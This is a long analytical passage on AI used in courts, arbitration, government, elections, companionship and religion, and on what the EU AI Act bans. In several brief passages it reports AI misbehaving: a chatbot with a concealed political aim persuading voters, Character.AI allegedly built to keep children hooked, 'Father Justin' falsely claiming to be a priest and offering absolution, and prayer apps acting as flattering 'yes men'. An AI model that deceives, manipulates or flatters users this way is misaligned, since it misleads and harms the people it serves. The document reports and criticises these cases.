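The trial judge later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight. That may be true, but no one can rerun the decision without the scores to check, and a judge affected by automation bias could sincerely say the same thing.

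The judge decided Loomis's sentence, using the COMPAS scores as advice. If the scores did harm Loomis, part of the fault lay in using a proxy for a purpose it didn't fit. The court lists four purposes of sentencing: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people away from the public. A prediction of reoffending has no bearing on how much punishment someone deserves. Wisconsin's corrections department notes that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested early and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if they have never committed a violent offense. In Robbins's terms, COMPAS gives a descriptive output, and the court's limits are meant to stop judges from treating it as an evaluation. The secrecy had a different cause, since the company wanted to protect its product from competitors.

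### Whether COMPAS was biased

The court found mixed evidence on how well COMPAS predicts. The state cited studies that scored its predictions between 0.50 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A 2007 study found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among California prisoners. A 2010 California study found that the general score met the usual standard of 0.70, but the violence score didn't.

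A larger dispute began two months before the ruling, when the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to get a high-risk score and then not reoffend, while white defendants were more likely to get a low-risk score and then reoffend. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) notes that the Wisconsin ruling cited this investigation. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, disputed the analysis, arguing that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

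Both claims can be true. Suppose, with invented figures, two groups of 1,000 defendants each. In group A, 500 will reoffend, and in group B, 200 will. A program labels 500 people in A as high risk, of whom 300 reoffend, and 200 people in B, of whom 120 reoffend. The label is equally reliable in both groups, since 60% of the people who get it reoffend. The program also correctly labels 60% of the reoffenders in each group.

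But 500 people in group A never reoffend, and the program wrongly labels 200 of them, or 40%, as high-risk. In group B it wrongly labels 80 of the 800 who never reoffend, or 10%. People in group A who never reoffend are therefore four times as likely to get the high-risk label as those in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect, no program can produce a label that is equally reliable for both groups and also has the same rates of both kinds of error in each.

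Someone therefore has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and that decision can't be replaced by better engineering. Engineering can reduce the conflict by making predictions more accurate, but only as far as the data allow. Data on reoffending usually record new arrests, not new crimes, so if police watch one neighborhood more closely, its residents will seem to reoffend more.

Neither side compared the program with people. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid did so in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), by giving short descriptions of Broward County defendants to people recruited online. These people had no legal training, but they predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, getting roughly two in three cases right. They also wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones, even when the descriptions left out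 race. These results reflect poorly on COMPAS, but they also suggest that a court wouldn't get rid of the disparity by going back to human predictions.

### Chinese courts and the Estonian "robot judge"

Chinese courts use AI widely. *Automating Fairness?* (2021), by Rachel Stern, Benjamin Liebman and colleagues, describes how they have used software to make judgments more uniform and to monitor judges. It found that the data were incomplete and the algorithms often untested. In July 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation.

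Officially, the AI only advises, and rules that China's Supreme People's Court issued that December confirm this. But a judge who disagrees with the system has to write an explanation that superiors can read, while one who agrees has nothing more to do. This could make an unusually harsh judge reconsider, but it could equally discourage a judge who has noticed something unusual about a defendant. According to the newspaper, an official at the court credited the technology with cutting judges' average workload by more than a third, which is evidence that it saves time but not that it improves verdicts.

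Estonia has never had an AI judge, though it is often named as the first country to have one. In March 2019, Wired reported that the country's justice ministry had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design a "robot judge" for small claims. Many articles repeated the story, including Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, which said the system would decide claims of less than €7,000 and that the parties could appeal to a human judge. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the Wired article misleading and said there had never been such a project "or even an ambition" for one.

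Estonia did not run a pilot project with a robot judge, so it isn't evidence that AI judging works or that it is dangerous. The Estonian Ministry of Justice was instead using machine learning to transcribe hearings and remove names from published decisions. It also planned to automate the order for payment, a simple debt-collection procedure that court officials already ran largely by computer. The ministry says that about half of all civil cases go through this procedure, so automating it would affect far more people than a robot judge pilot, though human judges would still decide disputed cases.

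### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

In arbitration, two sides agree to have a neutral person settle their dispute privately instead of going to court. The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that has handled more than eight million cases since 1926, began offering an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it handles only two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses, and only if both sides opt in. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that the developers trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

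The AI first summarizes each side's submissions, and the parties check the summary for accuracy. The AI then evaluates the claims and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. Letting the parties correct the summary partly addresses Meliniotis's worry about AI summaries.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the association says the tool can shorten a case from 60–75 days to 30–45. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports promised cost savings starting at 35–45%. It also reports that the AI arbitrator hadn't issued any awards by March 2026, four months after its launch. These savings were therefore forecasts, and nobody could yet judge the quality of its awards.

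Quinn Emanuel attributes the delay partly to the need for both sides to agree. Whichever side expects to do better with a human can refuse. The association has since offered a simulator that gives one side a non-binding prediction of the result, partly in the hope that trying it will make people less skeptical.

The AI arbitrator only advises, because a person must authorize every award. How much that person decides will depend on how often arbitrators change the drafts, a figure the association could publish once there are enough cases. If arbitrators rarely change anything, either the drafts are excellent or the arbitrators aren't reading them closely. Giving arbitrators some drafts with deliberate mistakes would help show which.

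Human arbitrators can also use AI without telling anyone. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the plaintiff accused one of the association's arbitrators of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute with the video game company Valve. Bloomberg Government reports that a federal court in California dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the accusation. A Canadian decision did set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would notice such reliance without glaring errors, such as citations to cases that don't exist. As AI makes fewer of these errors, an arbitrator who lets it decide the whole case will be harder to catch.

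### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented an AI system called Diella ("Sun") as a member of his new cabinet. Public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts, have long been a source of corruption in Albania. Rama promised that Diella would decide all tenders and make them "100% corruption-free", The Journal reported. If Diella had been given these decisions, it would have been the clearest case so far of a government handing political power to AI.

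Diella had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's public services website. The national information agency, AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). Before its promotion, it had helped issue 36,600 digital documents.

The promotion had little legal effect. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree appointing the cabinet didn't include Diella and instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. When Rama played a speech by Diella in parliament, opposition members banged on their desks and walked out. Artan Fuga, a communications professor, told DW that the avatar had distracted the opposition,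 which argued about Diella instead of the government's legitimacy.

There is no public evidence that Diella has decided any tender. In February 2026, Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) described it as still a chatbot. In November 2026, Diella presented a new centralized purchasing system in a video (JavaNews.al, *Më pak burokraci*, 2026). But the Albanian Media and Information Agency's official account of the launch, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says that humans will still make the decisions. Rama said that the government was ready to start building the system. He expects Diella to gather each company's records from more than 40 public registers and to help draft requirements and evaluate bids.

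The plan is therefore now for an AI that advises rather than decides, and so far Diella has mostly handled paperwork and publicity. Judging by Rama's own figures, Albania could also make progress without it. He said that contracts negotiated directly, with no competition, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, before any AI was deciding tenders. If corruption falls further after the new system starts, it will be hard to tell how much Diella contributed.

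The people who run Diella are a bigger problem than its algorithms. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Nobody had been indicted by August 2026, and Diella's own development wasn't among the suspect tenders. Even a system that scored every bid impartially would depend on whoever wrote the requirements and supplied the data. An official could write requirements that only a favored company met, and the system would correctly choose that company.

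The actor Anila Bisha agreed to let the website's assistant use her face and voice for a year. During a live broadcast, she discovered that her likeness was being presented as a member of the government. She sued for €1 million, and the government says her claim has no basis.

Diella had predecessors. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* begins its list with a 2017 petition to put Alisa, a Russian voice assistant, on the ballot for president. The petition's promoter doesn't seem to have tried to register the candidacy. These cases show that politicians and activists find the idea of an AI ruler useful for attracting attention, but provide almost no evidence about how AI would govern.

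### Chatbots as voting advisers

AI has had a more practical role in politics as a source of information for voters. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, 21% of adults told the polling center AP-NORC that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). This figure is much higher than the 8% in Pew's survey who said they were asking chatbots for election information, but it includes people who only planned to use AI.

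Some of the answers voters got from chatbots were probably wrong. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

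Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface rather than the one ordinary users see. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

The chatbots were giving advice, and the harm came from wrong answers. A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline may lose her vote, but the state publishes the right date, so companies can find and fix such mistakes. These errors are therefore a reason to keep chatbots away from voters only until they are fixed. The test didn't measure how often voters get wrong answers from a web search, a relative or a busy election office, or how many people had acted on a chatbot's wrong answer.

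Answers about whom to vote for are harder to check because there is no official answer. A chatbot could give accurate facts about both candidates and still favor one by choosing which facts to mention first. An accuracy test wouldn't detect this kind of influence, which matters most on a procedural view of elections.

### Replika and Character.AI

Replika, the companion program in one of the loneliness trials, served as a romantic partner for many users, some of whom paid for a version that would take part in erotic role-play. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to children. Around the same time Luka removed the erotic features worldwide. Companions that had been affectionate the day before now changed the subject. Some users were so distressed that the moderators of a Replika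 forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March Luka restored the old version for people who had joined before February.

*Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, found that many users felt their companion had become someone else after the update. These users were more likely to mourn the old companion and to think less of the new one. Their reaction resembles grief more than annoyance at losing a feature.

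Replika took the place of a partner, rather than deciding or advising, and so shaped what its users came to expect and want. The distress in February 2023 came from the business model, under which a company owns one side of the relationship and can change it overnight. Neither bad optimization nor an error was the cause, since the program did what Luka had told it to do. A human partner can also change or leave, but not because a third party has revised its policy. A rule that gave users notice and a way to keep the old version might help, but making the companion more skillful wouldn't, because users would then have more to lose.

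Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, faced much graver accusations. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that the company had designed its product to keep children hooked. Other families sued too. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

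If Garcia was right, her son was harmed by a product optimized for time spent chatting, which is a very poor proxy for a child's good. But the case was settled, so no court decided whether the design caused his death. The lawsuits also can't show how common such harm is. Among millions of young users, some would have been in danger even without a chatbot, and teenagers who were calmed by a late-night conversation have no reason to sue. Still, parents and lawmakers don't need to know the exact rate to decide that companies should have to show a product is safe before children use it.

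Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Forty-two state attorneys general then objected to the sale of its users' conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the service will keep running and users' data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

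This last harm doesn't depend on how the chatbot behaved. A character may have comforted someone who told it about an affair or an illness, and never misled them, but a stranger can still buy the record. A friend who goes bankrupt can't sell what you told them. Walzer's worry about dominance fits the case well, because a buyer paid for access to confidences that people had shared for other reasons.

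### Confession and prayer

In August 2024, St. Peter's Chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, put an AI version of Jesus in its confessional. Visitors could speak to it in about 100 languages, and a face behind the lattice replied. The chapel set it up with researchers at a local university as a two-month experiment called *Deus in Machina*. The chapel asked visitors not to share personal information and told them that the conversation wasn't a confession.

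The Guardian reported that more than 1,000 people used the AI Jesus installation, and that two-thirds of the roughly 230 who left feedback called it a spiritual experience. That is only about 150 people, and visitors who were moved were probably more likely to leave feedback. Some visitors found the answers trite. The AI Jesus gave advice and may have shaped how some visitors thought about their faith, but it didn't claim to perform a sacrament. Marco Schmid, the theologian behind the project, said he wouldn't install it permanently because the responsibility would be too great.

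In April 2024, Catholic Answers, a group in California that explains and defends Catholic teaching, released "Father Justin", a chatbot with the face and collar of a priest. Futurism reported that the chatbot claimed to be a real priest, took a user's confession, offered absolution and said that parents could baptize a baby in Gatorade. Within days, Catholic Answers removed the collar and the title "Father" and presented the character as Justin, a lay theologian.

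Father Justin made two kinds of mistake. The answer about Gatorade was a factual error, since Catholic baptism requires water, and a better model would get it right. But a better model still could not absolve anyone, because under Catholic doctrine only a priest can. A more eloquent Father Justin would have made matters worse by convincing more people that they had been absolved. Catholic Answers seems to have recognized this, since it kept the chatbot as an adviser on doctrine and withdrew only its claim to be a priest, without any law requiring the change.

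Commercial apps now reach far more believers than either experiment did. In September 2025 The New York Times reported that one of them, Bible Chat, had more than 30 million downloads. Ryan Beck, the chief technology officer of a competitor, Pray.com, told the newspaper that such chatbots are generally "yes men", which is the concern about prayers that adapt to whoever is saying them. Companies that sell subscriptions have a reason to keep users pleased, but a believer who is about to do something cruel may need to hear that it is wrong. Download counts don't measure how often the chatbots just agree with users, and many people may use the apps only to look up a verse. To find out, researchers could describe the same quarrel to a chatbot from each side and check whether it tells both people they were right.

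## What the EU AI Act prohibits and what it only regulates

Catholic Answers decided for itself that its chatbot shouldn't claim to be a priest. EU lawmakers have made some such decisions for everyone in Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI outright.

Article 5 bans specific practices, such as an employer's use of software that reads employees' moods from their faces. No part of the Act keeps AI out of courts, elections, relationships or worship altogether.

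### Four levels of risk

The Act sorts uses of AI by how dangerous EU lawmakers consider them. It bans the most dangerous and allows high-risk systems on conditions such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. For some other systems it requires only disclosure, and it leaves the rest unregulated. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices. Eight bans took effect in February 2025 and the ninth on December 2, 2026.

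The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of the Act. The Act binds providers, who put AI systems on the market, and deployers, who use them in their work. It doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, or to research before a system's release. Someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes has no duties as a deployer, but the system's provider still has duties.

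The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore owe up to €140 million.

Each ban applies only when a practice meets all of several conditions, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Commission's guidelines on these conditions aren't binding, and the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* stresses that each case needs its own assessment.

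### Manipulation, exploitation and social scoring

The ban on manipulation covers AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or subliminal ones, which work below a person's awareness. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies whether distorting people's behavior is the system's objective or only its effect.

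These conditions are hard to meet, even for a chatbot with a hidden political aim like the one Velez and colleagues tested. The chatbot is arguably deceptive because it conceals its purpose, and it may change some votes. But a regulator would also have to show that voting for Cole instead of Rivera was likely to do somebody significant harm, which seems difficult. The ban may therefore not cover the kind of political influence that is hardest to defend on a procedural view of elections.

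The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission reads the ban on subliminal techniques as covering influence on people's values and opinions as well as their decisions. This is the closest the Act comes to addressing Ji's worry about AI that shapes what people want. The Forum considers the criterion highly subjective, and it may be hard to apply.

A separate ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It applies when an AI system exploits the vulnerability, materially distorts the person's behavior, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm, even without deception. If a company designed an AI companion to keep children hooked, as Megan Garcia alleged of Character.AI, this ban would fit best. Loneliness isn't on the list, so a lonely adult might have to argue that it counts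 as a specific social situation.

Social scoring means rating people over time by their social behavior or personality. The Act bans it if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior. If a city refused a family a nursery place because the parents often returned library books late, that would resemble what Walzer calls dominance, because the parents' standing in one part of life would decide what they got in another. The ban leaves room for scores that stay within their own setting. For example, a bank can use a credit score for loans, though the Act treats such scoring as high-risk.

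### Predicting crimes and recognizing people

The Act bans AI that predicts solely from profiling or personality traits whether someone will commit a crime. Police may use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts. The word "solely" makes it harder to apply the ban to a program like COMPAS, which used Loomis's criminal file as well as an interview.

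The Act bans using AI to build or expand a facial recognition database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The law firm Wiggin notes that the ban doesn't cover voice recordings, or collections of faces that nobody uses for recognition. Searching for pictures of a particular suspect is also outside the ban, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

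Another ban covers systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as their faces, to work out their race, religion, philosophical or political views, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The ban doesn't cover the labeling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, and it has an exception for law enforcement.

Police may not use live facial recognition, or other live biometric identification at a distance, in public places except for three purposes:

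- to search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack
- to find or identify suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even for these purposes, a country must first pass a law allowing it, and police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. They need approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start without it and must request it within 24 hours. No one may make a decision with adverse legal effects for a person based solely on the system's output.

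### Intimate images and child sexual abuse material

The newest ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X. Grok gained new picture-editing features in late December 2025, and users began creating and sharing many sexualized fake images of women and girls, according to *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026).

The original Article 5 didn't cover AI tools that undress people in photographs. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the prohibitions, explains that the bans on manipulation and exploitation don't apply because such a tool doesn't manipulate the person in the photograph into doing anything. Lawmakers agreed in March to add a ban, as The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reported,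 and adopted it in July.

Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. This second ban has exceptions for people with a legal right to produce the material, such as police investigating a crime or experts testing a system's safeguards.

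A provider breaks the rules if the system is intended to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this. A deployer breaks the rules only by using a system for this purpose, so someone who gets such an image by accident doesn't break them.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, lists many things the ban doesn't cover, including cartoons, nudes of unidentifiable people, apps for trying on clothes that don't expose intimate parts, and medical images made with the patient's consent. It also allows people to brighten an existing intimate picture or change its background, as long as the edit doesn't expose more.

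The ban covers AI-generated sexual images of adults only when the person shown hasn't consented, so two adults may still have such images made of themselves. It is meant to protect people who never agreed, not to keep AI out of people's sex lives. More realistic images do those people more harm, so better technology won't remove the reason for the ban.

### Emotion recognition at work and in education

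The ban on emotion recognition comes closest to excluding AI from an area of life, because it applies only in workplaces and educational institutions. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the Commission's original 2021 proposal for the Act didn't include the ban.

*Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner* (2025), from the Danish government's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, gives two reasons for the ban on AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. One is that the systems are unreliable. A smile doesn't always mean that someone is happy, and the way people express feelings varies between cultures, situations and individuals. Mistakes can then lead to discrimination. The other is that employers and schools already have power over the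 people being watched.

Unreliability is a provisional reason for a ban, because a better system might read faces correctly. Unequal power could still be a reason even then. An employee who dislikes a new manager can now protect themselves by hiding it in a meeting, which a perfectly accurate system would make impossible.

The ban applies only when somebody supplies or uses an AI system to infer a person's emotions from biometric data at work or in education. The Danish agency reads "workplace" broadly, to include home offices, video meetings and job interviews. Education includes admissions and online courses that students have to use. A school therefore may not use AI to read pupils' emotions during an exam to catch cheating.

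The agency illustrates the distinction with an invented company that films its staff in meetings. Software that infers from their faces and voices which employees lack enthusiasm is illegal, but software that only counts how often each person smiles is not, because it doesn't infer what they feel. But a manager could easily draw that conclusion from the count, so the difference may mean little to the staff.

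The ban on emotion recognition protects employees and students but not customers or visitors. It stops a call center from analyzing its workers' voices for signs of anger, but not its callers' voices. Outside work and education, the Act classifies emotion recognition as a high-risk use.

The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons. It could cover a tool that helps an autistic employee recognize colleagues' emotions, or one that makes conversations more accessible to a blind student. According to the Danish agency, the organization must document why it needs the tool, and must use a suitable alternative if there is one. Measuring job satisfaction doesn't count as a medical reason. Software that warns a pilot of fatigue doesn't need the exception, because fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion.

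The ban leaves a larger gap for written text. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that the ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from writing because text isn't biometric data. By that reasoning, Article 5 wouldn't stop an employer from using a language model to identify staff whose messages seem resentful, though data protection law might. The argument about unequal power applies equally to inferring emotions from employees' messages and from their faces.

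Even with this ban, the Act allows many uses of AI at work and in schools. Employers may use it to sort job applications and universities may use it to score exams, though the Act classifies both uses as high-risk.

### Judges' assistants and political persuaders

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The last of these, point 8, covers verdicts and elections.

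Under point 8, AI is high-risk if it is meant to help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case. Similar tools for alternative dispute resolution are also high-risk if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator would therefore probably be high-risk in Europe.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists programs that draft judgments as examples of high-risk systems, along with programs that generate decisions on small claims or orders for payment, the procedure that Estonia planned to automate. Transcribing a hearing isn't high-risk, but it may become so if the system also summarizes the main arguments or selects the important ones. Meliniotis thought AI starts to influence a judge at this point.

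Some court tools fall within point 8 but are exempt because they don't materially influence the decision. One example is a program that sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance. If it also recommended which claims the court should admit, it would lose the exemption, even if staff reviewed every recommendation.

The AI Act's strongest statement about verdicts is in *Recital 61*, which says that AI may support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity." It makes no exception for a machine that judges better than people, so it reads like an exclusion on principle. But a recital explains a law and helps courts interpret it, and doesn't create a duty by itself. Article 5, which lists the prohibited practices, doesn't mention verdicts. A country that let AI decide small claims alone would go against the recital and might violate other laws such as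 the GDPR, but it wouldn't be committing a prohibited practice under the AI Act.

AI is also high-risk if its purpose is to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The text of the annex, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, leaves out tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as software for organizing a campaign. The Commission's examples draw some fine distinctions:

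| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that tries to persuade voters to support a candidate | Yes |
| Choosing which voters see a political advertisement | Yes |
| Recommending the party closest to a voter's views | Yes |
| Drafting slogans for a party to review and publish itself | No |
| Scheduling rallies and volunteers | No |
| Neutral chatbot from an election authority, giving polling times | No |
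| Scanning and counting paper ballots | No |

This largely matches the difference between helping citizens choose and trying to influence their choice. But classification depends on the provider's intended purpose. A general chatbot that favors one candidate by accident would therefore probably not be high-risk under this point, no matter how many voters asked it for advice.

### Relationships and worship

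Relationships and religion are not among the eight areas. A dating service may rank partners by any objective, unless it manipulates or exploits people in a way the Act bans. If Ben has a program write his messages to Anna, his use is purely personal, so the Act doesn't require him to tell her.

The same two bans apply to AI companions, as does a duty of disclosure. Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to inform people when they are interacting with AI, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* explains. Disclosure would help someone who mistook a chatbot for a human, but it would have done little for the Replika users who grieved in February 2023, because they knew their companion was a program. The Act also classifies a companion as high-risk if it reads emotions from a user's face or voice.

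Religion appears in Article 5 mainly in the ban on inferring beliefs from biometric data. For example, nobody may sell a camera system that guesses from people's faces which passers-by are Muslim. The ban protects believers from being identified but does not regulate who may preach or pray. A church may use AI to write its sermons, and a prayer app may learn its users' beliefs from what they type. If Father Justin were offered in the EU today, its provider would have to tell users they were talking to AI but could still let it recite the words of absolution.

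The Act reasonably goes no further here, because whether a machine can hear a confession is a question of doctrine that a congregation can settle for itself.

The Act's legal basis also favors rules about practices. The Act aims partly to improve the EU's internal market, and *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* traces its approach back to product-safety and data-protection legislation. The same article criticizes the Act for having no chapter on public authorities and largely neglecting problems such as how officials should give reasons for decisions based on opaque systems. Product-safety law is good at identifying dangerous features but poorly suited to deciding who should judge a defendant.

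### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. For the uses in Annex III, they were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the July 2026 regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, they start on August 2, 2028.

EU lawmakers gave practical reasons. The technical standards for compliance, the national supervisory authorities and the Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk were all late. The guidance was due in February 2026, but Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that a draft appeared only on May 19. Companies would have had less than three months to work out whether the rules applied to them.

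Until December 2027, a European court can use AI to draft judgments, and a political party can send voters a persuasive chatbot, without meeting the Act's high-risk rules. Models already on the market by then also get a grace period, which ends if the provider significantly changes their design. The Act's prohibitions and other laws still apply.

### The Commission's first review

The Commission has to consider every year whether Article 5 needs changing. It published its first review in May 2026 and set at least two conditions for adding a ban. A new or emerging practice that Article 5 doesn't cover must undermine EU values or fundamental rights, and a gap must remain despite other EU laws.

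Most member states that took part in the consultation saw no need for changes yet. They argued that the bans had applied only since February 2025, that enforcement hadn't started, and that there was little experience to learn from. One suggested considering a ban on AI for making malware, but the Commission thought existing laws seemed to cover it.

The Commission also received 547 responses from companies, campaign groups and others. Slightly more than 10% proposed new bans. The Commission counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied with the current list, so the consultation is weak evidence of how many were actually satisfied.

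The Commission rejected several proposed bans, including those on AI for managing migration, cloned voices in consumer apps, and AI-generated personas in political messaging, because they didn't seem to meet the threshold for a ban. The decision on political personas is defensible. In the experiments, AI persuaded people mostly by making many claims, and disclosure and limits on volume are milder remedies than a ban. But the Act's stricter rules for political chatbots are among those postponed to 2027.

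A member state and many other respondents were worried about AI companions and mental health chatbots. The Commission replied that the most harmful ones may already fall under the bans on manipulation and exploitation, and that a chatbot sold as a treatment may have to meet the rules for medical devices. Most other self-help chatbots don't fit any high-risk use in Annex III. The Commission decided to monitor companions closely and collect more evidence before proposing changes. This is a fair response for adults, since the loneliness trials have been short and their results mixed. It is weaker for children, because a study that followed them to adulthood would finish too late to protect them.

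To look for harms, the Commission examined 3,791 incidents reported, mostly in the news, between January 2024 and May 2025. About a fifth were relevant enough to Article 5 for a closer look. This method can find fake nudes and frauds, but it is much less likely to find the harms that principled arguments describe. If an AI court gave a defendant a correct sentence and nobody bore the moral weight of it, newspapers would not report it as an incident. Susienka could still argue that the practice undermines human dignity, which is one of the EU's values. The Commission's conditions therefore don't rule out a principled ban, but its search for evidence makes one unlikely.

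### Are the bans too narrow?

In Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, the women's rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz objects that the new ban on AI-generated intimate images protects only identifiable victims, which sets a "significantly higher threshold" for protection. The other bans have similar limits. The ban on scraping facial images does not cover voice recordings, the ban on emotion recognition applies at work but not at the border, and manipulation is banned only if it is likely to do significant harm.

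The usual objection to broader bans is that they would catch harmless uses. Because the ban on intimate images restricts freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, EU lawmakers defended it as "closely tailored". A ban on all AI images of naked bodies would have covered mammogram software and much art. A ban on all emotion recognition would take away an autistic employee's emotion-recognition tool.

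This reply is a very strong objection to banning AI from whole spheres. A law that kept AI out of the courts would prevent its use for transcribing testimony, removing names from judgments and telling people which form to file. A law that kept it out of elections would prevent an election authority from using a chatbot to tell voters when the polls close. None of the arguments for human verdicts or for self-government is a reason to give up these uses.

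This argument is less persuasive against extending a ban to cover one more carefully described practice. For example, lawmakers could forbid employers to infer their staff's emotions from messages and still allow a program that warns a writer that her own email sounds angry. They would only have to specify whose emotions may not be inferred, and by whom, as they already do by limiting the ban to places where one side has power over the other.

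The case for extending the ban to migration is even stronger. An asylum seeker has less power over a border official than an employee has over a manager, and may lose far more if a system misclassifies fear as dishonesty. The Commission saw no immediate need for a ban because it had no evidence that the high-risk rules would be insufficient. But those rules won't apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet have evidence of how well they work.

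## Other laws and institutional rules that reserve roles for people

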